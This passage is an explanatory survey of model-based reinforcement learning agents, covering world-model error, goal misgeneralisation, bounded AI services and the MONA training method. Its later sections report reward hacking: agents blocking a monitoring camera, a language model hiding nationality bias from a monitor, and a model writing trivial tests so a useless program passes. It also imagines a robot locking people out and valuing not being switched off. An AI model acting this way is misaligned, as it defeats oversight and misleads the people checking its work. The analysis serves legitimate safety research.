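Here ε is the largest error the model makes in one step when it starts from the true state, and L is the largest factor by which the environment can stretch the difference between two states in one step. At every step, the existing error is multiplied by up to L, and the model adds up to ε of new error.

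Suppose the household robot's world model is wrong by at most 1 mm per step:

| L | Limit after 16 steps | Limit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 | 1.6 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 3.6 cm | About 138 m |

If the environment shrinks differences, as when a cup slides into a fitted holder, the error levels off. If it preserves them, the error adds up steadily, and if it stretches them, the limit soon becomes useless. Li and colleagues consider stretching normal when objects touch, which happens often in the robot's kitchen. For example, a gripper that closes 2 mm too far to the left may tip the cup over instead of lifting it.

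The formula gives a worst case, and real errors in a kitchen don't reach 138 metres. But it explains why DreamerV3 stops predicting after 15 steps and uses its critic to estimate later rewards. The critic can also be wrong, but its estimate doesn't require predicting hundreds of states first. Schrittwieser and colleagues also suspected that longer searches helped MuZero less in Atari games than in Go because its model errors were larger in Atari.

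### Training a world model on distant outcomes

Most world models are trained to predict the next step or a few steps, with a loss that weights early and late errors in a trajectory equally. If L is above 1, early errors cause larger errors later because they have more steps to grow. Li and colleagues therefore trained a world model to predict up to 100 steps ahead directly. Their Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM) takes the current observation and the whole sequence of actions, and predicts the final observation in a single step. This avoids compounding errors from intermediate predictions, but the model has to learn a harder function.

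They compared it with ADM, a model that processes actions one at a time and normally trains on at most three steps. They also trained ADM on up to 100 steps to separate the effect of the training from that of the design. The table shows the average squared error in predicting the joint positions and speeds of a simulated walking humanoid, all scaled to comparable units.

| Steps ahead | ADM, trained on up to 3 steps | ADM, trained on up to 100 steps | DPWM, trained on up to 100 steps |
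|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Most of the gain came from the longer training, which reduced ADM's error at 100 steps by about 60%. Changing the design from ADM to DPWM added comparatively little. But the longer training also more than doubled ADM's error for the next step.

Models trained on up to 100 steps stayed fairly accurate at 200, but those trained on up to 50 became much less accurate soon after step 50. DPWM wasn't always the most accurate over long horizons. With random actions in the simulated cheetah task, MoSim, a model with built-in physics, had a lower error at 200 steps (0.32, compared with 0.51 for DPWM, both on a different scale from the table's).

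These tests measure only prediction. Li and colleagues didn't use DPWM to control anything, and better predictions don't always make a better agent, as Lambert and colleagues found with their pole-balancing models. DPWM also predicts one moment at a time. An agent would have to query it separately for every step to add up the rewards along a trajectory, and its training doesn't make these predictions consistent with each other.

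### Planning with subgoals

Agents can also look further ahead by planning in larger steps. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) say in *FF-JEPA* that searching over individual actions takes too much computation and is ineffective for long tasks. Their agent adds a second predictive model, which proposes the next subgoal without reference to individual actions.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results for a similar division of labour. Its agent, ID-WM, has two world models. The high-level model generates situations that the agent could reach within 25 steps, but not the actions needed to reach them. The planner searches for a chain of five such situations that ends as close as possible to the goal. A second search then uses the low-level model, which predicts the effects of individual actions, to find a way from each situation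 to the next.

For the robot, the chain of subgoals might run from the sofa to the kitchen door, then to the shelf, and only the second, low-level search would plan its wheel movements. A plan of 125 steps needs only five high-level predictions in a row. The agent observes its real situation after each subgoal, so low-level errors don't accumulate over the whole route.

The planner could still exploit errors in the high-level model. It chooses among possible next situations by adjusting the random numbers from which the model generates them. Extreme numbers can produce impossible jumps, so Zhou and colleagues penalize the planner for choosing such numbers.

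ID-WM was tested on PushT, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position and also finish in the right place itself. The table shows success rates when the agents saw only images. The single-level planner used the same low-level world model as ID-WM, so the difference in their success rates comes from the added level.

| Distance to the goal | Single-level planner | Another hierarchical planner | ID-WM |
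|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

The added level hardly mattered at 25 steps, but at 75 steps it raised the success rate from zero to half. Results were better when the agents received exact positions instead of images. Across six tests with exact positions, including a maze and a room divided by a wall, ID-WM succeeded in 96% of attempts on average and the single-level planner in 41%, which is the 135% improvement that Zhou and colleagues report. Nearly all of the improvement came from pushing the block, since the two planners scored 99% and 97% in the maze.

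Planning improved on imitation in long tasks only when the tasks were unfamiliar. An agent that imitated recorded behaviour did as well as ID-WM, which plans, when the block's goal was always the same. With random goals, the imitating agent succeeded in only 15% to 21% of attempts, compared with 77% to 100% for ID-WM.

ID-WM had at most 2,000 steps for each attempt, less than a tenth of what Dreamer 4 needed to get a diamond, and its planning is slow. It also pursues a goal that someone specifies, without a reward predictor or a critic. But it finds its own subgoals, which people supplied for Dreamer 4. It can do this because its designers split the world model in two, so in this case dividing the agent further extended how far ahead it could act.

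## Goal pursuit: whether a trained agent has the goal its reward describes

Someone gives ID-WM's planner its goal, but DreamerV3 and MuZero receive only a reward, and a high score doesn't show what the trained agent is pursuing. Suppose the household robot trained in rooms where the table always stood under a window, and it now delivers every cup. It may be taking the cups to the table or to the window, since both would have earned the same reward in training.

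At least three readings of its behaviour fit the same score:

- **It seeks reward.** The robot delivers cups because deliveries produce reward, and it would skip the delivery if it found an easier way to get the reward.
- **It pursues something that went along with reward in training.** This could be cups on the table, as its designers intended, or cups near a window.
- **It has habits that only look like a goal.** The robot has learned to reach when it is in front of a shelf and to turn left at the sofa, and in the training rooms these reactions add up to a delivery.

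### Why reward need not be the goal

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that talk of reward-seeking agents confuses the training system with the agent it produces. The training system runs agents in environments, records the results and uses them to make better agents. When the robot delivers a cup, the training system uses the reward of 1 to adjust the robot's parameters, rather than giving the robot something of value to keep.

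Drexler also denies that reward is in general a utility, meaning a measure of how good outcomes are that can be added up and compared. DeepMind's agents for multiple Atari games received scores on unrelated scales, and researchers had to keep adjusting the scores to get useful learning signals. Designers also reward steps they don't value in themselves, such as milestones on the way to a Minecraft diamond. The point about scales is weaker for DreamerV3 and MuZero when they train on one task, since the return adds up rewards on a single scale.

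Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* examines what training does to the agent's network. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. A delivery robot of this kind would press a hidden button that registers a delivery rather than deliver a cup for no reward.

Turner instead expects training to strengthen the robot's responses to cups, shelves and tables. Reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations, and the robot's network is responding to those objects while it delivers a cup. If nothing in the network is aimed at reward itself, training cannot strengthen such an aim. A very capable robot might later work out that the button produces reward and still have no reason to press it.

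Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily make reward their goal, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly care about it. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but Turner argues that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in practice because a real agent never tries everything. For example, a robot that has never pressed the button can't learn how much reward pressing it gives.

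The essay reports no experiments, and a 2023 note says that it addresses model-free policy gradients. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows the claim to say that an agent trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a policy gradient can produce an agent that follows reward. Suppose the robot can deliver to two tables, only one of which earns reward, and the designers change which one at random times. If the policy has a memory and receives its recent rewards as input, training favours switching tables after a few unrewarded deliveries. The robot would then follow the reward from table to table even with its parameters frozen.

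### What changes with an explicit reward predictor

Turner's argument leaves out a direct way that a representation of reward affects what MuZero does. Before each action, MuZero's search compares possible futures by their predicted rewards and values.

The search maximises predicted reward, and the prediction can be wrong in the same way a policy can. If a MuZero robot is rewarded for putting a cup on a table, and the table is always under a window during training, the robot may learn to predict a reward of 1 for any cup near a window. When someone moves the table, the search will still find a good route to the window, so the robot will be pursuing something that only correlated with reward in training.

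The hidden button is a similar case. If the robot pressed it by accident during training, the reward predictor could learn from the stored reward, and later searches might find the button. If the robot never pressed it, the predicted reward for pressing it is a guess.

Better predictions of the environment don't correct a wrong reward predictor. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that they could make the problem worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In MuZero, the policy and value function also guide the search, so the reward predictor alone doesn't determine what the agent does. In tests by Hamrick and colleagues, switching off search after training usually reduced performance only slightly, so much of the behaviour could come from what the policy had already learned.

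DreamerV3's actor doesn't use the reward predictor when it acts, and it trains with Reinforce, one of the two algorithms mentioned in the note in Turner's essay, so the argument applies to it almost as written. Drexler's distinction also fits, because the reward predictor and critic can stay in the training system when the actor is deployed. MuZero is deployed with its reward predictor and value function. Drexler accepts that "levels can be collapsed" and that having points of control does not by itself prevent accidents or abuse.

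Imagination training weakens the step of Turner's argument that relies on the agent never trying the button. Dreamer's actor can try it in imagination. If the button is within 15 steps of a stored situation, and the reward predictor happens to predict a reward for pressing it, the actor can learn to press it before the real robot has done so.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tests what agents pursue when something that always accompanied the reward in training no longer does. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward described. This differs from a failure of capabilities to generalise, in which the agent becomes incompetent.

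| Game | Training | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
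| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The reward functions were correct throughout. In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Half the keys in the test were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward. An agent that sought reward and understood the game would have skipped them. This agent behaved as if keys were the goal, and it sometimes got stuck trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

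When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level picked up somewhat more of them than an agent that couldn't see coins, so it had learned something about coins, but usually not enough to change its course.

The agent's actor and critic had also learned different things. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have been wrong about where the agent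 was going.

To tell whether moving right was a goal or just a habit, Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing two explanations of a recorded path. Either an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, or a "device" following a fixed rule did. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent produced a path leading competently to the goal's old position. The probability was 6.7% for a path that got stuck after the starting position changed. They didn't apply the calculation to CoinRun, and it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

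All the game-playing agents were trained with PPO, which is model-free, so the results don't show how often Dreamer or MuZero would misgeneralise. But the causes that Langosco and colleagues describe are not specific to PPO. A feature must correlate with reward in training and be easier to learn than the intended goal, and a learned reward predictor or an actor trained in imagination could also learn such a feature.

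### When the reward changes for a model-based agent

A related series of tests did use MuZero and Dreamer, but it measured how agents adapt to a new reward rather than what an agent pursues once training ends. In the version in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022), one target is worth 4 and the other 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere.

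The first target's reward then falls to 1. From then on, the agent is confined to a small area around that target and gets experience only from there. An agent with a good world model should still be able to work out that the second target is now the better choice from almost everywhere else.

DreamerV2 and PlaNet both failed this test when controlling a simulated two-part arm. When the agents kept their old experience, their reward predictors continued to overestimate the reward at the first target. When Wan and colleagues instead replaced that experience with some random play as the reward changed, DreamerV2's reward predictor learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet failed in a similar way, although it has no actor whose learned behavior could explain this. It chooses actions by planning with its reward predictor, which gave wrong predictions.

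In an earlier version of the test, a car has to climb out of a valley. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero adapted much better than a model-free method in this version but remained well short of an ideal planner. Wan and colleagues think this is partly because MuZero updates its value function only for situations it visits, so other situations keep their old values after the reward changes.

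The problem has a partial remedy, at least for Dreamer. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 adapted successfully, with suitable settings, when its replay buffer discarded old data only near new data. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the test, with random rewards and an environment whose rules also change.

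A failure here shows that information about a new reward may not reach every part of the agent that depends on it, so an agent can have an explicit reward predictor and still act on an outdated reward. It doesn't mean that the agents had become fixed on the first target, because they kept learning throughout.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Watching an agent is an unreliable way to tell whether it has a goal or a habit, because almost any behaviour looks purposeful if one picks the purpose afterwards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

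The calculation starts with a utility function, U, that the agent might be pursuing. For a single decision, it models an agent that pursues U with some degree of reliability, β:

π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × expected U after action a)

At β = 0, this model chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. For each level of success, it's the most random policy that achieves that level, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent pursues it. MEG then measures how much better the best such model predicts the agent's real actions than a random guess among k actions:

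MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k)]

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

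Suppose the household robot only has to decide whether to carry the cup left or right, and it always goes towards the window. In the training rooms, where the table is under the window, its MEG is 0.69 for both the table and the window. In test rooms where the table and window are on the same side only half the time, its MEG is still 0.69 for the window but 0 for the table. MEG can therefore distinguish the two goals, but only with data from rooms where the table and window are on different sides.

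MacDermott and colleagues also calculated MEG in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal next to a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. For agents that played perfectly, it fell as the goal area got bigger, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

An agent that can affect next week only through what is true tomorrow must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's situation as towards next week's. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a Minecraft agent that reliably makes iron pickaxes, which can mine diamonds, may be indifferent to diamonds.

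Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, and may be intractable for large agents. The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes, and a goal the researcher leaves out can go unnoticed. Because MEG is based only on behaviour, it can't distinguish an agent that delivers cups to get the reward from one whose goal is the delivery itself, unless the two behave differently in the test.

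### Agents that must encode a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that one can also recover an agent's model of its environment from its choices alone, if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the shelf, then hold the cup, then reach the table", or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to that length, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition in the environment to within

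error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the robot could be asked to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts to close its gripper around a cup, either succeeding at most 70 times or succeeding more than 70 times. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a competent robot will choose the second goal. As the threshold is raised, it would switch to the first goal at around 90, and that switching point shows the success probability that its policy reflects.

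If P is 0.9 and an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 11 sub-goals, the formula limits the error to 14 percentage points. For goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the limit falls to 4.5 points. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,001 sub-goals must still encode the probability to within 4.2 points. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate world model if its goals are long enough.

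Richens and colleagues proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because an optimal policy for such goals gives no information about the transition probabilities. In their experiments, which used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error in the recovered model shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This happened even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main condition.

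The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent observes everything and can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that don't observe everything. Only the extension would cover a kitchen where a cup is hidden behind a cereal box.

DreamerV3 and MuZero don't fit the theorem's assumptions well either, because each trains on one reward function and neither receives a goal as input. Dreamer 4 receives tasks but rarely succeeds at the longest ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Dreamer's actor contains a second world model. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. And since the tester supplies the goals, the result shows which goals an agent can pursue,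 not which it would pursue if it were given none.

### Tests for coherent goal pursuit

An agent shows coherent goal pursuit if a single stable objective best predicts its behaviour over many steps, including when circumstances change. Engineers could test for this by freezing the agent's parameters, so that it can't learn a new task, and then changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If it seeks reward | If it pursues a correlate of reward | If it has habits |
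|---|---|---|---|
| A chair blocks the usual path | Goes round it | Goes round it | Pushes against it or stops |
| A new door makes the trip shorter | Uses the door | Uses the door | Keeps to the old route |
| Someone moves the table away from the window | Goes to the table | Goes to the table or to the window, depending on the correlate | Repeats its old movements |
| Broken cups now earn the reward, and the robot has the information to know this | Drops cups | Keeps delivering | Keeps delivering |

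We can use the chair and the door to distinguish habits from goals, but not to identify which goal the robot has. Moving the table can distinguish one correlate of reward from another. We have to change the reward itself to distinguish a robot that seeks reward from one that wants cups on the table.

That last test is less informative for DreamerV3 than for a planner. A frozen DreamerV3 actor doesn't receive rewards as input, so it would probably keep delivering cups even if training had made it as reward-seeking as possible. Replacing the reward predictor can redirect a planner without retraining, as it did in the pole-balancing experiments, and doing this to MuZero would show how much of its behaviour depends on predicted reward.

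A robot that gets stuck at the chair may still have a goal but be bad at going round chairs. Engineers would have to check separately that it can go round one, for example by putting the chair somewhere else. A robot that does get round the chair may be acting out of habit if chairs often blocked its path in training, so the obstacle has to be one that it has rarely or never met on that route.

One success is weak evidence, so the engineers could pool the results from all the changed rooms and check whether one utility function predicts them better than a separate rule for each room. With MuZero, they could also run every test with and without search. If the robot finds its way round the chair only when it searches, then probably the policy has learned habits and the search produces the goal pursuit.

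## Bounded service: the definition applied to these agents

An agent can pass every test for coherent goal pursuit and still stop when its job is done. For example, a robot may go around a chair, use a new door and find a table that someone has moved, all to put one cup on that table. Drexler's case for AI services is about systems with goals this limited, and his 2019 report describes them in enough detail to check whether MuZero and DreamerV3 fit the description.

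### What counts as a service

One of Drexler's examples is Google's machine translation system. Its goal is to translate the sentence in front of it, and a far more intelligent version would still have no goal beyond that sentence. His chapters on optimisation and on instrumental goals describe such a system by four conditions:

- The task has limits in space, time and scope.
- The system has to finish with limited time and resources.
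- Effects beyond the task have no value for it.
- Developing the system is a separate task from delivering the service.

These conditions are Drexler's reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same subgoals: to keep existing, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Drexler answers that these subgoals are useful only to an agent whose goals concern the future. A translation system that spent an hour securing its power supply, for example, would only finish its sentence an hour later. Drexler also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, and which would therefore allow a highly intelligent system to have a small goal.

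In Drexler's view, training such a system harder should then make it safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because the room for them would slow it down. If the household robot lost a little reward for each unit of energy it used and each object it moved other than the cup, more thorough training would make it disturb less of the house. Designers could also set the penalty for computation above its real cost, which would discourage the robot from modelling or planning anything unrelated to cups. A bounded goal doesn't have this effect without such penalties, because a robot that gains nothing from breaking a vase will still knock it over if it stands on the quickest route.

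A narrow goal can also have wide consequences. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns a single game, but "best possible" has no upper limit. The agent's time and resources must therefore be limited as well as the scope of its task.

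### Imagination, curiosity and goals

Drexler also discusses agents like Dreamer. He cites Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models agent as an example of systems that learn a model of the world and use it for "imagination". He also cites agents that explore out of "curiosity", meaning that their training rewards new experiences. He notes that this open-ended training seems to conflict with the idea of bounded services.

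Drexler answers that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals. People acquire life goals as well as skills, but he attributes this to biology, because people evolved in competition and each learns from a single life in a single body. On this view, practising bounded tasks, however many, doesn't give an agent a life goal. A robot could explore the whole house during training, simulate thousands of trips through it, and then use what it learned to fetch one cup.

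This is most convincing for an agent like DreamerV3, whose actor works without the reward predictor after training. A bonus for new experiences would shape the actor's behavior during training and then disappear. An agent like MuZero searches for high predicted reward before every move, so the bonus would keep affecting its choices if the reward predictor had learned it. The robot might then leave the cup to look inside an unfamiliar cupboard. Engineers would have to remove the bonus from the predictor before delivery, or train the predictor without it.

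If open-ended training does produce an opaque agent with troublesome goals, Drexler suggests that developers could extract its skills into a compact system without those goals. He thinks this can be easier than learning the skills again from experience. It may be harder than it sounds, because the CoinRun agent's skill at reaching the end of a level and its tendency to ignore the coin were the same behaviour. A developer who copied one would probably have copied the other.

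Drexler concedes that machines that act flexibly in the physical world could be disruptive in places from industrial parks to battlefields, and that those that act flexibly on information could manipulate politics or absorb people's attention. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. He also sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and warns that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals.

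The most worrying case Drexler describes is a reinforcement learning system that can read and write on the internet and has the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares would fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make that happen. He therefore claims only that advanced AI can consist of bounded services and that developers have good reasons to build it that way.

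### Three agents against the definition

The table applies the conditions to MuZero playing one game of chess, to DreamerV3 in Minecraft, and to a hypothetical household robot that earns a reward of 1 for every cup it delivers and never stops learning.

| Condition | MuZero in one chess game | DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task can be finished | Yes, when the game has a result | Nearly: each of twelve items earns a reward once | No, there is always another cup |
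| Limited time | Yes | Yes, at most 30 minutes | No |
| Limited resources | Yes: legal moves and 800 simulations per move | Yes: whatever one game world contains | Only if designers add limits |
| No value beyond the task | Yes | Yes | No, all later deliveries count |
| Development apart from delivery | Yes, once training stops | No, it learned throughout the experiment | No |

MuZero meets every condition and is the clearest case of coherent goal pursuit among the three. The result of the game has full weight from the opening move, so giving up a queen to win thirty moves later counts as much as winning at once. One objective, winning this game, should predict its moves better than any list of habits. Coherent goal pursuit is therefore compatible with bounded service, because coherence describes how consistently a system works towards its objective, while the bounds determine where that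 objective ends. A robot that repeated its old movements all day without finishing anything would have neither property.

Minsky's chess player, unlike MuZero, can do things other than move pieces. MuZero can't acquire more machinery, because its only actions are moves on the board and its model predicts nothing outside the game. But its training loss doesn't penalise computation, so training doesn't push it to use less. People set the limit of 800 simulations per move, and it would run 80,000 if they allowed it.

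DreamerV3's task is almost as well bounded. Each milestone counts once, so the agent's undiscounted reward for an episode can't exceed 12, and after the diamond only changes in its health affect its reward. These bounds limit how far the agent pursues the subgoals on Bostrom's list, but several remain within those 30 minutes. It gathers wood and iron, makes better tools and has reason to stay alive, because a dead agent reaches no more milestones.

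DreamerV3 also lacks the penalties for side effects that Drexler recommends. Its reward falls when it loses health, but not when it damages anything else. If it dug through a village to reach iron, its return would be the same as if it had gone around.

The household robot fails almost every condition. Anything that helps with later cups could be valuable to it, including a full battery, an empty kitchen and not being switched off. But it could have the same world model, critic and actor as DreamerV3, trained with the same losses, so the difference between the two agents must come from something else.

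### Changing one thing at a time

To find out where, we can keep the robot's networks and losses fixed and change its circumstances. In this example, a round trip to the shelf takes 30 steps and ends with a delivery. The trips are slow because people get in the way. The robot could spend 60 steps locking them out of the kitchen, and every trip after that would take 25 steps. The table shows the return from each choice.

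| Discount factor and end of the episode | Leave the door open | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, no end | 2.84 | 1.92 |
| 0.997, no end | 10.60 | 10.70 |
| 0.999, no end | 32.8 | 37.2 |
| 0.999, ends after one delivery | 0.97 | 0.92 |

With the same networks and the same reward for a cup, changing the discount factor can change whether locking the door is worth the delay. It isn't worth it at 0.99, but it clearly is at 0.999, where an actor trained well on this return would learn to lock people out. At 0.997, the value that DreamerV3 uses, the two choices are so close that small errors in the critic would determine which one the actor learns.

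Ending the episode after one delivery makes locking the door pointless again, even at 0.999, because there are no later trips to speed up. This works only if training treats the end as final, as DreamerV3's does. If engineers cut the recordings off after each delivery and let the critic estimate what would have followed, the later trips would count again. The robot also has to stop after one delivery when it is in use. An actor trained on single deliveries has no experience of what comes after one, so its training gives little indication of what it will do if nobody switches it off.

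A designer who wants to keep the long horizon could instead take away the option. A robot that can't turn a key can't lock the door, whatever its discount factor, but it might get the same effect by pushing a chair against the door. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) considers restricting actions sensible in environments that people understand well, but points out that a safe set of actions is hard to define in the real world, where there are usually many ways to reach an outcome. The rules of chess define every possible move, but there is no complete list of what a robot could do in a kitchen. An internet connection, as in Drexler's example of the money-maximising system, adds far more actions than anyone could check.

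Learning after deployment doesn't change the return, so a robot whose episodes end after one delivery has no reason to lock the door even if it learns every day. Continued learning affects whether the robot discovers which actions increase its return. If it has never locked the door in real or imagined training and its actor stays frozen, it is unlikely to start, even with a discount factor of 0.999. If it keeps learning, locking the door once by accident could be enough for the world model to learn how much faster the next trips were. Training in imagination could then teach the actor to lock the door regularly. Tests run before the accident would not have revealed the problem.

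Drexler expects developers to separate learning from acting for practical reasons. He uses the example of self-driving cars, where many cars send their experience to a central developer, who trains a new version and can test it before it is used on the road. Similarly, a thousand robots could gather experience in kitchens a thousand times as fast as one, and no robot would change its behaviour between updates.

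In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) separated the two even further. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, the source code of simulated environments, including the rules for what happens next and for rewards. Codex wrote a program to control the agent in each environment and could revise it after trial runs or by comparing it with recorded data. The finished program ran without a language model and did not learn. Across their tests, these programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning while using much less experience.

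People can read such a program before they use it, which is an advantage over a network. But Codex wrote it to maximise the same discounted return as a reinforcement learning agent would. If that return favoured locking the door, a good enough program would contain a line to lock it. Separating development from delivery keeps the behaviour fixed and makes it easier to check, but doesn't by itself limit the goals that behaviour can serve.

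### An experiment with shorter horizons

The kitchen door is only an example, but Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon on trained agents. They were looking for a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent to maximise

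reward for this step + approval for this step

and to ignore every later reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. Without it, the household robot would have no reason to roll towards the shelf. With it, the robot rolls there because the overseer expects this to help, and locks the door only if the overseer thinks that's a good idea.

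Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, it can gain by influencing every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the current step's state, reward and approval.

The Camera Dropbox test uses a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution took 5 steps and blocking the camera took 15 steps in total, the agent would earn 0.95 for the first and 1.85 for the second.

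Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with horizons from 1 step to the full 50. With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent pushed one box into the hole as intended. With longer horizons, it became more likely to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of the experiment, reports that 91.5% of episodes ended in reward hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA. Blocking the camera also reveals a weakness in using the end of an episode as a bound, because training will teach an agent to postpone the end if it can and gets more reward by doing so.

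The more boxes the agent needed to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the trick. It needed up to three in versions where the boxes were partly transparent. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest undesirable strategy takes, so they would have to guess low. However, when the approval was very inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

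The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had only two steps each. In one, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

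The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants of one nationality, and to use that tone when making its decision. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4, and its decisions hardly changed when the researchers switched the nationality on an application. The models and rewards were the same, and the only difference was whether the reward for the decision could influence how the model learned to write summaries.

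In the remaining experiment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed them. After ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on proper tests that the researchers had withheld.

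Unlike Dreamer and MuZero, these agents had no learned world model, and their grid was tiny. But all three tests kept the agent's structure the same and changed only the horizon, and each time that was enough to produce or prevent the unwanted strategy.

Shortening DreamerV3's imagined rollouts from 15 steps to one would not be enough to apply MONA, because the critic's estimate would still include the value of later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues describe intermediate versions of MONA that add up the rewards for a few steps and then add the overseer's approval. This has the same form as DreamerV3's bootstrapped return, with the approval in place of the critic's estimate. The crucial difference is that the critic learns from the rewards that follow from the agent's own behaviour, whereas the overseer has to judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

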